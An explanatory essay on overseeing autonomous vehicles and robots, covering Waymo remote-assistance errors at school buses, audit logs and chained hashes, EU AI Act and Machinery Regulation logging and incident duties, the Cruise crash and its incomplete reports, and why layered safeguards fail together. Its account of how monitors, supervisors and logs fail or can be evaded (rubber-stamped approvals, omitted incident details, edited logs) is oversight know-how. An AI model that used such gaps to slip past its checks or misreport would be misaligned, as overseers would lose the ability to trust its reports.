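The case is part of a wider problem in which remote staff may have mostly had no role. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports 19 violations recorded by Austin's schools and six by Atlanta's. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because the cars could pass a school bus after slowing or stopping. In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether that fix was adequate, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the fix was in place.

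Waymo responds that it has received no school bus citation since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*). This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a citation requires someone to record the violation. Koopman notes that most reports came from Austin because its buses have enforcement cameras.

### Answers that release a machine

The Waymo car in Austin had already made the safe choice. The agent's answer removed that protection, and the two possible mistakes have very different consequences:

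| | Agent answers "Yes" | Agent answers "No" |
|---|---|---|
| **Signals are active** | The car waits, correctly | The car may hit a child |
| **Signals are not active** | The car waits without need | The car drives on, correctly |

A "No" that releases a cautious machine should need more evidence than a "Yes" that keeps it waiting, because a wrong "No" may injure someone before anybody notices. A wrong "Yes" causes some delay, and the agent or the car can correct it a moment later.

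All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but his office reasonably concludes that the Austin case casts doubt on this. A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there. Rejecting an answer is much harder when the car requested it because its software was uncertain. If the software treats "No" as final, it has nothing left to check the answer against.

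One remedy is to require a second agent to approve every release. Suppose agents judge whether 1,000 buses have active signals, 900 of the buses do, and the agents are wrong 1% of the time. Nine cars would then drive past active signals. If a second agent reviews every "No" without seeing the first answer, and the two agents make mistakes independently, the expected number falls to 0.09. The extra work is small, because only about 108 of the 1,000 answers need a second review.

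The real benefit would be smaller, since both agents may see the same bad image. If half of the mistakes come from the image, the second agent would prevent only about half of the nine violations. Different evidence would help more. For example, the car could wait until its own cameras show that the stop arms have folded in, or until the bus drives away.

The wording of the question also matters, because an agent asked "Is this a school bus with active signals?" can release the car with one word. The agent could instead be required to mark the stop arms on the display and choose between "extended", "folded" and "cannot tell", and the car would move only if the agent chose "folded". This could also reduce automation bias.

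But stronger checks make a surge worse. During the power cut, most of the correct answers were presumably "go ahead", so having a second agent check each of those would have nearly doubled the work. Companies should use the second check only for releases where a mistake could kill someone and the car cannot detect the danger itself. A car at a dark junction can watch for cross traffic as it edges forward, but a child behind a school bus may be hidden from it until the last second.

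Managers can also undermine these checks by rewarding speed. Waymo states in its letter that it measures agents by correctness and handling time. Handling time is a sensible measure when an agent is asked whether a passenger left a bag on the seat, but it should not count against an agent who takes another 20 seconds to look for a stop arm.

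## Records, incident reports and audit after the fact

The NTSB has not yet explained why a remote agent in Austin gave a Waymo car the wrong answer about a school bus. If Waymo stored the image the agent saw on screen, an investigator can probably tell whether it was blurred or the agent misread a clear image. If Waymo stored only the answer, the investigator has to guess, and a wrong guess may lead the company to retrain its staff when it should have replaced a camera.

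### From event to change

Suppose a hospital's linen robot stops beside a bed and requests permission to pass on the left. The supervisor agrees, and the robot drives over a visitor's foot. An audit of this accident has six steps:

1. The robot and the supervisor's console record events as they happen.
2. Staff preserve the evidence by taking the robot out of service and copying its memory.
3. An auditor reconstructs the accident by putting all the records on one timeline.
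4. The auditor looks for causes in every layer, including the automatic checks and the supervisor's working conditions.
5. The manufacturer or the hospital alters the machine or its rules.
6. Someone confirms, weeks or months later, that the change worked.

Video evidence of an accident can be lost within hours, because many cameras record in a loop, replacing the oldest video with new video. If the loop holds two hours and the night staff send the robot back on its round, it will have recorded over the accident by morning.

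If the supervisor approved a bad path while the console showed an image four seconds old, most supervisors would have done the same, and blaming this one would not fix the delay. The auditor can also replay the accident by feeding the recorded sensor data into the same software, and then into a corrected version. The corrected version's replay is reliable only up to the moment when it would have moved the robot differently, because after that the cameras would have recorded something else.

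CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft standard on logging, defines an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process". In the hospital, the manager who decided to have one person supervise every robot at night should give evidence to the audit but not lead it.

Under the AI Act, a change to a machine normally requires a new conformity assessment if it is a substantial modification, meaning that the provider did not plan it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. A provider that expects to retrain the machine's controller should therefore describe those updates in the original assessment. Otherwise, the need for a new assessment will give it a reason to avoid fixing problems that an audit finds.

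### What to record

To judge whether the supervisor acted reasonably, the auditor needs records from both ends of the radio link:

| Record | What the auditor can find out |
|---|---|
| Sensor data from before and after the contact | Whether the robot's sensors could detect the foot at all |
| The learned controller's proposal | Whether the planned path crossed the foot, or the robot left its path |
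| The runtime monitor's verdict, with its measurement and threshold | Whether the monitor missed the foot or accepted too small a gap |
| The image and options on the supervisor's screen, and when they appeared | What the supervisor could have known, and how long they had to look |
| The command, with the times of sending and receipt | Whether the robot acted on an old answer |
| Software version, map, settings and active overrides | Whether the robot was running what the manufacturer had tested |
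| The difference between the clocks | Which event came first |

Clock errors deserve more attention than they usually get, because they can reverse the apparent order of events. Suppose the robot logs the contact at 10:14:08.2 and the console logs the approval at 10:14:08.9. The robot seems to have moved without permission. But if the console's clock is two seconds ahead of the robot's, the approval came 1.3 seconds before the contact, and investigators have to look at the supervisor's screen instead of the robot's software. The CEN draft requires technical documentation to justify the accuracy of any timestamps. A simple precaution is to have the devices compare clocks every few minutes and log the difference.

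Some of the most useful log entries record expected changes that did not occur. The draft European logging standard prEN 18229-1, which DIN and the other national members of CEN received for comment in May 2026, includes these in its definition of an event. For the linen robot, this could be a brake command after which the wheels kept turning, or a request that nobody answered.

Each transfer of control also needs two log entries. The CEN draft splits a transfer into one controller releasing the controls and another taking them over. If the log contains both times, an auditor can find a half-second gap when neither the robot nor a remote driver was steering.

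Recording everything is expensive. A camera that produces 5 megabits a second fills 54 GB a day, so 120 robots with one camera each would need about 1,200 terabytes for six months. Most operators will keep brief records of every event but save video only around triggers such as a contact or a stop. Those video clips will miss accidents that the robot does not detect. A robot with no bump sensor near its wheels, for example, may drive over a foot without triggering a recording. The hospital could keep all video for three days, which gives the visitor time to complain, and save short random samples for longer.

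The manufacturer must also decide what happens when the memory is full and, under the CEN draft, document it. Overwriting the oldest entries is acceptable if nobody has marked them as evidence. A robot that can no longer record anything should finish its task and park.

These records cover employees as well as machines, and managers could use them to discipline supervisors for slow answers. The hospital should limit their use to safety and agree on the limits with staff before recording starts.

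### Chained hashes

A company that expects a lawsuit may be tempted to edit its logs. Chained hashes make such editing detectable. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from data, and with a good method any change to the data gives a completely different code. Each record's hash also depends on the hash before it:

hash of record n = H(content of record n, hash of record n − 1)

Here is a shortened, invented example. Real hashes typically have 64 characters.

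| Record | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:14:07.1, foot detected at 0.9 m | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 10:14:07.9, brake command sent | 7c1e | b94a |
| 3 | 10:14:08.2, contact | b94a | 20d7 |

If someone changes the time in record 2 to 10:14:07.2 to hide a slow response, the record's hash will no longer be b94a. Record 3 still contains b94a, so the mismatch exposes the change.

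The person could then recalculate every later hash, which takes a computer very little time. To guard against this, the hospital can send the latest hash every hour to someone outside its control, such as its insurer. If anyone rewrites the chain afterwards, its hash will no longer match the insurer's copy. The copy also reveals whether someone has deleted recent records, but only those made before the hospital last sent a hash.

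If a faulty sensor measured 0.9 m when the true distance was 0.4 m, the chain preserves the wrong number. The method also doesn't force a company to hand over its records.

### The duties in EU law

The AI Act's basic logging rule, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, requires that high-risk systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after sale and monitor its operation. Article 12 does not list what a robot must record.

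Four other articles build on this one:

| Article | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for an appropriate period, at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and report serious incidents to the provider |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's lifetime, following a written plan |
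| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities, investigate them and take corrective action |

activeMind.legal's *Article 19* quotes the rule that providers must keep logs for at least six months, and Secure Privacy gives the same minimum for deployers. Other laws, particularly data protection law, can change these periods. In July 2026, the European Union dropped a compulsory template for the post-market monitoring plan under Article 72. The Commission must instead publish guidance that includes a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

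Under the Act, a serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider must report as soon as it establishes a link between the incident and the AI system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It has at most 15 days in general, 10 days for a death, and 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement.

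These periods start on the day the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. If a hospital learns of a serious injury and tells the manufacturer ten days later, the manufacturer may have only five days left to report it. Contracts should require the deployer to tell the provider about a serious incident within a day. If the deployer cannot reach the provider, the European Commission's *Article 26* makes the deployer responsible for reporting the incident.

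Providers may send an incomplete report first and complete it later. Until they inform the authorities, they must not alter the system during an investigation in a way that could affect later findings about the causes. A provider that needs to repair a dangerous fleet at once can still comply by setting one robot aside untouched, copying the software and logs of the others, telling the authority and then installing the repair.

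The Commission was due to issue guidance on these reports by 2 August 2025. It did not open a consultation on a draft until 26 September, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025).

*Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026 as the date the reporting duty took effect. But the rules that define high-risk systems apply from December 2027 at the earliest, so the duty probably covers no systems until then.

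The rules that the Commission must write for industrial robots will reflect Articles 12, 19, 72 and 73 but need not reflect Article 26. If a warehouse stores the robots' logs on its own server, the manufacturer may not control them, and the warehouse has no corresponding duty to keep them. A buyer can close this gap with a clause in the purchase contract.

Providers of AI in surgical robots and other medical devices report only fundamental-rights breaches under Article 73, because medical device law has its own system for reporting injuries.

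Section 1.2.1 of Annex III to the Machinery Regulation sets two recording rules. The control system must enable a log that covers data "generated in relation to an intervention". The log must also show which safety software versions anyone installed after the sale, and it must remain available for five years after each upload. Machines with self-evolving behaviour must also enable the recording of data on safety-related decisions by software-based safety systems, and this data must remain available for one year after collection.

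"Intervention" is ambiguous here, but it probably means a change to the software, since the five years run from an upload. The rule therefore may not cover records of a supervisor pressing "stop", though a careful manufacturer would log both kinds of intervention.

Both rules exist only to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request, and they give an injured visitor no access. The EU's new Product Liability Directive helps that person more because it lets courts order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

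The legal minimum of six months for keeping logs is too short for a proper audit. An auditor checking whether a repair reduced accidents may need records from the six months before it and the six months after. An operator that deletes logs after six months will have lost all the earlier records by the time the later ones are complete.

### The logging standards

Two standards give engineers more detail, but neither was final on 5 June, when Smith (2026) described them in *Two standards, one architecture*. ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard on AI system logging, had just reached the final-draft stage. The CEN draft is an earlier version of it. prEN 18229-1 had just entered public enquiry. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité also lists prEN 18229-1 as under development, although the related quality management standard, EN 18286, has already been published.

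According to Smith, the international standard supplies the technical specification, and the European one connects it to the AI Act so that manufacturers can claim a presumption of conformity. The catalogue lists the two drafts for publication in May and June 2027, about half a year before the first high-risk duties apply. If prEN 18229-1 skips its formal vote, CEN and CENELEC will start on the next version immediately after publication, so the first edition may soon be replaced.

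The international draft gives each log entry a time, a source, an event code, the data and, if useful, a severity. It lists a user override as an example of an event. According to the draft, developers cannot fully know what is worth logging until a system is running, which is a good reason to review the list of events after every audit.

prEN 18229-1 has a narrower aim than an accident investigator would like. In the context of Article 12, it defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct how the system was functioning, well enough to verify that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The linen robot could pass that test and still have driven over a foot. On retention, the draft is stricter than the Act's minimum. Where harm would be irreversible, the provider must keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. For a robot that works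 near people, that could mean years.

### Recorders in cars and robots

Cars have for decades carried event data recorders, which store a few seconds of speed, braking and similar data around a crash. American rules long specified five seconds of data before the crash at two samples a second, and in December 2024 NHTSA adopted a rule extending this to 20 seconds at ten samples a second. In the EU, all new cars have needed a recorder since July 2024. United Nations rules for automated lane-keeping require a second device, which logs when the system is switched on or off and when it signals the driver to take over.

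In 2017 the roboticist Alan Winfield and the social computing researcher Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box" for robots, modelled on aircraft flight recorders. It would continuously store sensor data and the robot's internal state, so that investigators could find out why the robot acted as it did.

| | Event data recorder | Automated-driving recorder | Ethical black box |
|---|---|---|---|
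| Records | Around a crash | When control changes hands, and at certain manoeuvres | Continuously |
| Contents | Speed, braking, seat belts | Changes and requests, with their times | Sensor data, decisions and actions |
| Useful for finding out | How the car moved | Whether the driver or the system was in control | Why the robot moved |
| Status | Required in new EU cars | Required for approved lane-keeping systems | Proposal |

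The ethical black box suits robots best, because a robot can hurt someone without anything that resembles a crash. But its records may not show why the robot acted as it did. With a learned controller, the box can record the input images and the output command, but an investigator still has to work out what in the images produced the command. A recorder on the robot also doesn't capture what a remote supervisor saw, so the supervisor's console needs one too.

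### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver struck a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m). According to Cruise's recall notice to NHTSA, the software had misclassified the impact as a side collision, and it was designed to move the car out of the traffic lane after a collision of that kind.

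The car recorded the dragging, and Cruise employees knew about it by the next morning. But Cruise left it out of the written report it sent to NHTSA that day, and out of its next report, ten days after the crash.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles said Cruise had at first shown it video only up to the initial stop, and that the department learned of the rest from another agency. Cruise disputed this. A law firm that Cruise hired found that staff had tried to play the whole video but had connection problems, and that they did not mention the dragging.

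| Authority | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| California Department of Motor Vehicles | October 2023 | Suspension of Cruise's driverless permits |
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 penalty |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million penalty and extra reporting duties |
| US Department of Justice | November 2024 | $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement |

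In the agreement with the Department of Justice, Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. The three payments totaled about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company backed by General Motors. The suspension hurt Cruise far more, because it took the company's driverless cars off California's roads.

A better report form might have kept staff from leaving the dragging out of their report. If the form had included the question "Did the vehicle move after the first contact?", staff would have had to mention the dragging or lie outright in writing, and fewer people are willing to do that than to leave something out. The form should also require the account to continue until the machine is at rest and everyone is free of it. Chained hashes would not have helped, because nobody needed to alter the log to leave something out of the report.

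Authorities should also be able to obtain the complete record themselves instead of watching a clip the company selects. Under the AI Act, a company that gives an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request risks a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide turnover. A company may lawfully submit an incomplete first report, but it should state which minutes are missing.

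### What an accident-free period proves

In the same recall notice, Cruise estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The range is wide because it is hard to estimate a rate from a single event. A period without any events also provides less information about the rate than most people expect.

The 3/n rule for tests of automatic checks has an equivalent for hours of operation. Suppose dangerous events occur independently at a constant rate r per hour. The probability of seeing none in N hours is e^(−rN). The highest rate that is still compatible with such luck, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

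e^(−rN) = 0.05, so r = 3.0 / N

A fleet of 120 robots running continuously for six months accumulates 120 × 4,380 = 525,600 hours. If nobody is hurt, the 95% upper bound on the injury rate is 3 / 525,600, or about 5.7 injuries per million hours. At that rate, the same fleet would injure about six people a year. A manager could therefore truthfully report half a year without an injury even if the robots were far too dangerous.

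| Injuries in 525,600 hours | 95% upper bound per million hours |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.7 |
| 1 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 12.0 |
| 3 | 14.8 |

To support a claim of less than one injury per million hours, this fleet would need to run for almost three years without an injury, and a major software update in the second year would weaken the claim. Counting idle time also makes the result look better. If the robots spend 60% of the time at their chargers, only 210,240 hours involve any movement, and the bound rises to about 14 injuries per million moving hours.

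The same limit affects the last step of an audit, which is checking that the repair worked. Suppose the fleet injured two people in the six months before a repair and nobody in the six months after. If the repair did nothing and the true rate is still two per half-year, there would still be about a 14% chance of a half-year without injuries, so the auditor cannot confirm the repair from injuries alone. Repeating the accident with a dummy, say 50 times with the old software and 50 times with the new, would show within days whether the repair worked, but only for that one situation.

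### Near misses and overrides

Near misses are more frequent than injuries, so they can reveal a change sooner. An auditor might count every time a person comes within a robot's braking distance while the robot is moving. If the count falls from 60 in one half-year to 30 in the next, with the same hours and the same number of people around, a difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

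The law requires little reporting of such events. The AI Act's reporting duty covers incidents that lead to actual harm. The Machinery Regulation requires EU member states to supply data every five years on accidents and serious "close calls", to help decide which machines need stricter assessment. Authorities can pass on only what someone has recorded, and robotics can change a lot between reports.

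A low near-miss count can also be a bad sign. If the robots' perception drifts, as in Negri's lighting scenario, they recognise fewer people, so the count could fall while the danger grows. An auditor should compare the robots' count with one from a fixed camera or staff reports.

Some accidents have few near misses before them. A robot that sets a pallet down on someone's foot may have set down thousands of pallets before without anyone standing close. If near misses in the aisles fall by half, the auditor still can't tell whether that hazard has changed.

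Override rates are even harder to interpret. Suppose supervisors rejected 8% of the robots' requests in January and 2% in June. The robots may have improved, or the supervisors may have stopped checking, as research on automation bias would predict. A second person can test this by judging a random sample of the June requests without seeing the supervisors' answers. If that person also rejects 2%, the robots have probably improved, but if they reject 7%, the supervisors are approving requests they should refuse.

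Audit samples must include approvals as well as overrides, because auditors who examine only overrides will miss every case in which a supervisor should have stepped in and didn't. Managers should avoid setting a target for the override rate, because supervisors can meet it by approving everything.

### What the audit layer must specify

The manufacturer and the organisation that uses the machine should agree on these items before it starts work. The example is again the hypothetical linen robot, and all figures except the legal deadlines are assumptions.

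| Item | What to specify | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Events | What creates a record, including expected events that do not occur | Every contact, stop, request, answer, missed deadline, override and settings change |
| Fields | What each record contains | Sensor data, proposal, verdict, screen image, command, software version, clock difference |
| Retention | How long each kind of record lasts, and who can stop its deletion | All video 3 days, video around events 2 years, event records and software versions 5 years; the safety officer can freeze any of them |
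| Access | Who may read, copy or export the records | Auditor and authorities in full, staff representatives after an injury, line managers only through the auditor |
| Review triggers | What starts an audit | Any injury, 3 near misses at one place in a month, a software update, or 6 months without an audit |
| Deadlines | When each step must be complete | Evidence copied within 2 hours, provider told within 24 hours, authority told within 15 days or 10 for a death, causes reported within 30 days |
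| Who must act | Who decides on each finding, and who can take the robots out of service | Head of logistics for site rules, manufacturer's safety engineer for software; either can withdraw the fleet |

The last item needs a named person with a budget. If an auditor recommends bump sensors for 12 robots and sends the report to a committee, each member can assume that another will pay for them. The person responsible should accept or reject each finding in writing by a set date, and give the reason for any rejection so that the next auditor can judge it. An accepted finding should stay open until someone has tested the change on the robots in use, because some of them may still be running old software after the repair has worked in the manufacturer's laboratory.

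## Whether the layers protect independently

A warehouse needs to know how much protection its safeguards give together. If an accident can happen only when both the automatic check and the supervisor fail, multiplying their small failure probabilities gives a very small probability of an accident. Chemical engineers do this calculation in layer of protection analysis. It is valid only if the layers are independent, meaning that one layer's failure does not make the other's more likely.

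### Multiplying the failure rates

Suppose a warehouse has ten situations a year in which a robot would injure someone if nothing intervened. The automatic check fails in one of 100 such situations and the supervisor in one of 10. If the failures are independent, the expected number of accidents is:

10 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 0.01 a year

That is one accident in a century. With the check alone, there would be 0.1 a year, or one in a decade.

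Now suppose a fifth of the check's failures also blind the supervisor, perhaps because both depend on the same camera. The check still fails 0.1 times a year. Of those failures, 0.02 a year blind the supervisor, and each of these leads to an accident. In the other 0.08, the supervisor fails one time in ten, which adds 0.008 accidents a year. The total is 0.028 accidents a year, or about one every 36 years.

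Functional safety engineers call the shared fraction the beta factor, β:

accidents a year = situations × check's failure rate × (β + (1 − β) × supervisor's failure rate)

| β | Accidents a year if the supervisor fails 1 in 10 | Accidents a year if the supervisor fails 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| 10% | 0.019 | 0.011 |
| 20% | 0.028 | 0.021 |
| 50% | 0.055 | 0.051 |
| 100% | 0.100 | 0.100 |

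When β is 20%, making the supervisor ten times as reliable lowers the figure only from 0.028 to 0.021, while halving β lowers it to 0.019. Adding a second camera may therefore prevent more injuries than excellent supervisor training.

The supervisor's failure rate has to be measured in situations that the check misses. The check is most likely to miss people who are hard to see, such as someone in dark clothes crouching behind a pallet, and the supervisor may well miss them too. This overlap raises β even if the two layers share no equipment. A drill in which a supervisor spots nine of ten dummies standing in good light may therefore understate the failure rate.

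Engineers also need a separate calculation for each kind of hazard. If five of the ten situations develop too fast for a person to react, the supervisor fails in all five. Even if the layers share no faults, the total is then 5 × 0.01 + 5 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.055 accidents a year.

The multiplication also leaves out any harm an extra layer could do. A supervisor who can cancel the check might wrongly cancel it in one of every 1,000 dangerous situations. That would add about 0.01 accidents a year, as many as the original calculation gave in total.

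### Faults that defeat several layers

A common-cause failure is one fault or condition that defeats two or more layers at once. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) recounts the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The plant had at least two of every safety system. When the flow of cooling water failed, the reactor shut down and backup systems started within seconds, as designed. But a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Backup water could not get through because someone had left valves closed after a routine test two days earlier, and another pump behind those valves would not have helped. No indicator in the control room showed that the valves were closed.

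The operators then made things worse by switching off the remaining backup pumps, which had started automatically. They had no direct reading of the water level and inferred it from another tank, which stayed full, so they believed there was too much water. They lacked the correct information that the automatic system had, and they overrode a layer that was working.

A warehouse can lose independence in similar ways:

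| What the layers share | How both fail | Design response |
|---|---|---|
| A camera | Dirt on the lens hides a person from the check and from the supervisor's display | Give the check a laser scanner or radar, and the supervisor a separate camera on the wall |
| A network or power supply | An outage cuts off the supervisor and a sensor that is not on the robot | Put the check on the robot with its own battery, and have the robot stop safely if the link fails |
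| A software update | A wrong distance scale shrinks the protective field and makes gaps look larger on the display | Keep the check's software separate, and update a few robots first |
| Trust in the check | The supervisor looks away because the check usually works | Give the supervisor different hazards to watch for, and measure what they miss |

Two sensors with the same weakness give much less protection than they seem to. If one camera struggles in steam, a second camera of the same model will too, while radar will usually still work.

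Designers have to consider what else a network or power outage would disrupt. A power cut in San Francisco made robotaxis request more help and also disrupted mobile phone networks. A robot that can wait safely by itself is better protected than one with a second radio that depends on the same substation as the first.

Updating a few robots before the rest catches obvious errors but not rare ones. Five robots running day and night for a week accumulate 840 hours of operation. If there are no dangerous failures in that time, the 3/N rule shows only that the dangerous failure rate is probably below one in 280 hours. A separate safety program gives stronger protection because most updates don't change it.

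Engineers can find many shared faults by disconnecting each camera, cable, server and power supply in turn, with nobody near the robot, and recording which layers stop working. If disconnecting one cable disables both the remote stop and the person detector, they should count the two as a single layer when assessing a failure of that cable.

### A supervisor who relaxes

A supervisor may pay less attention because the automatic check exists, even if the two layers use separate equipment. If this raises the supervisor's failure rate from 1 in 10 to 1 in 3, accidents in the first example rise from 0.01 to 0.033 a year with no change in the equipment.

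A more reliable check can make this worse. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, a study of people who inspect images one after the other, summarises earlier research on social loafing, or making less effort in a team than alone. In that research, people did not loaf when their partner was only moderately reliable, and a poor partner could make them try harder.

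Harvard JOLT Digest, a law journal's online publication, cites the 2021 crash of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182 as an example of professionals becoming less vigilant because automation is reliable. After the system that controls engine thrust malfunctioned, the pilots did not monitor the engine instruments for several minutes and failed to recover from the dive that followed.

The closest test of layered against single oversight comes from factory inspection. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had one group working alone search circuit boards for defects, while another group searched boards that a fairly reliable robot had already inspected. People who worked after the robot found fewer of the defects it had missed than people who worked alone.

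Two layers can still find more defects than one, even if the person relaxes because of the robot. Suppose a person working alone finds 80 of 100 defects. A robot finds 90, and the person, who has relaxed, then finds 6 of the remaining 10. Together they find 96, more than either alone. If the person had kept up the same effort, the total would have been 98, so relaxing doubles the number of missed defects from 2 to 4.

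No published experiment appears to have tested moving machines in the same dangerous situations with an automatic check alone, a supervisor alone and both together. The LEASH experiments compared robots with and without extra automatic checks but did not test a supervisor. Results from circuit board inspection may not carry over, because a robot, unlike a circuit board, can move towards someone while a person is checking it.

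A company could run part of this test itself by using a simulator to show supervisors 100 situations that the check is known to miss, mixed with ordinary ones. Waiting for 100 real failures would take too long, since a check that fails once in 100 situations would produce that many only after about 10,000 situations. If supervisors fail in 28 of the 100 missed situations instead of 10, the company should use 28% in its calculation.

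Hiding the first inspector's marks from the second can keep their judgements separate. A display can do the same for a robot and its supervisor by withholding the robot's classification until the supervisor has answered. Neither method works when the supervisor watches live video and knows that a scanner is running.

It is usually better to leave sudden hazards to the scanner and slow ones to the supervisor. The company should then not count the supervisor as protection against sudden hazards. If it wants a second layer against them, it can add another automatic check that uses a different kind of sensor.

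*Automation Bias in the AI Act (2025)* points out that the Act requires only the provider to enable supervisors to be aware of automation bias, although the bias occurs at the deployer, which assigns people to oversight. The deployer also has more influence over the supervisor's working day. A robot manufacturer can improve the display, but the warehouse that uses the robot decides how long a shift lasts and what other work the supervisor has.

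### Why audit is not another factor

An audit should not appear in the multiplication, because it takes place after the event it examines. A company that claims its audits catch nine problems in ten would be wrong to multiply 0.028 accidents a year by 0.1 and get 0.0028.

An audit helps by lowering the other numbers in the future. If an auditor finds that many failures come from a shared camera and the warehouse installs a second one, β might fall from 20% to 10%. The expected rate would then fall from 0.028 to 0.019 accidents a year once the new camera is working.

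Records may also show that staff rarely test the check. If a hidden fault can arise at any time and only a test reveals it, the fault has existed for half the interval between tests on average. For rare faults, this gives:

chance that the check is dead when needed ≈ faults a year × years between tests / 2

A check that develops a hidden fault once in 50 years and is tested once a year is out of action 0.02 × 1 / 2 = 1% of the time, which would explain why it fails in one of 100 situations. Testing every three months reduces this to 0.25% and lowers the accident rate from 0.028 to 0.007 a year. A perfect supervisor would lower it less, because β alone would still leave 0.02 accidents a year. More frequent tests help only with hidden faults, not when a working scanner cannot detect a person.

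### Oversight as a shield for the company

In theory, adding a supervisor who fails one time in ten cuts the accident rate by 90%. A company may therefore be tempted to hire someone to watch an unreliable machine instead of improving it.

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 policy documents on algorithms used by public authorities, such as tools that help judges assess defendants. The policies mainly assume that people can oversee these algorithms, but Green found that most research shows they cannot do so reliably. Requiring oversight anyway creates a false sense of security, legitimises flawed systems, and lets vendors and agencies shift responsibility to front-line staff.

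Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's analogy, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation, despite having had only limited control. Elish also calls such operators "liability sponges".

Less than two weeks after the Three Mile Island accident, a front-page headline read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". The operators had made serious mistakes, but managers had also ignored a filter that kept clogging and told workers to take shortcuts when testing valves. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors charged the car's operator but not Uber, although Uber had removed the second operator and suppressed emergency braking.

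Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026) summarises the work of law professor Melanie Fink, who warns that officials may be formally accountable for decisions they have neither the time nor the knowledge to influence. She argues that adding human oversight should not become an excuse to weaken other safeguards. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that human oversight often fails for reasons outside the overseer's control, and that the law should avoid making the overseer a scapegoat.

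Most of this work concerns decisions about people's lives, such as welfare payments, where an official may have minutes or days to think. A robot's supervisor may have one second, which strengthens Green's first objection, but only for sudden hazards.

A company can test whether it is using its supervisor to excuse a weak automatic check by setting the supervisor's failure rate to 1 and repeating the calculation. In the example, this gives 0.1 accidents a year. If that is unacceptable for a hazard too fast for a person to react to, the company needs a better check. A check that failed once in 1,000 situations would reduce the rate to 0.01 accidents a year, even without a supervisor.

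### Which replies hold for fast machines

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, accept much of the criticism but try to say when oversight does work. They set four conditions for an effective overseer:

- **Causal power:** the person can actually change what the system does or what follows from it.
- **Epistemic access:** they know enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk.
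- **Self-control:** they can choose an action and carry it out, which requires them to be able to stay attentive.
- **Fitting intentions:** they want to reduce the risk.

The first three conditions are also the paper's conditions for moral responsibility. A supervisor whose stop button does not work has no causal power, and so is not morally responsible for failing to stop the machine. A company that wants to hold its supervisors responsible must first give them the means to prevent the harm. This is a good answer to the moral side of Elish's criticism, but Sterz and colleagues warn against treating their definition as a blueprint for the law, and a court could still blame the supervisor.

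Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person who sees that a factory robot is milliseconds away from severely injuring a worker and hits the stop button by reflex. They count this as a real decision, so the person has self-control. But nobody can see, decide and press a button within milliseconds, and the arm would need further time to stop, so the person lacks causal power, the first condition. Applied this way, the conditions rule out a supervisor as protection against most sudden hazards.

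Sterz and colleagues note that people may avoid overriding a system if they lack a good explanation and know they will have to file a report. A warehouse should therefore let supervisors stop a robot without giving a reason first, and should not punish them for stops that turn out to be unnecessary.

The framework by Gaube and colleagues offers a different response to Green. It treats human oversight as one layer of a system's safety infrastructure, within a larger arrangement for managing risk. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so having a supervisor adds no protection unless that person prevents or lessens harm. The framework also requires explicit roles. When the researchers applied their template to hiring, they found that two overseers might each leave responsibility to the other. Two supervisors who share a fleet could do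 the same.

This suits fast machines as long as automatic checks handle the sudden hazards. But the researchers tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, not on robots, and they did not measure whether it prevented harm. A company could fill in every box and still have a supervisor who cannot react in time, so it also needs measured failure rates.

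In anticipatory oversight, the person makes their main decisions before the machine acts. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026), the person responsible for an AI agent writes down its purposes, the limits on what it may do, the considerations it should weigh, and the events that require human help. Afterwards, they inspect what it did and revise these instructions. For the hospital's linen robot, the purpose is to deliver linen, one limit is a top speed of 0.5 m/s near people, and one consideration is that patients' sleep matters more than speed at night. The robot must ask for help after two failed attempts to pass a bed.

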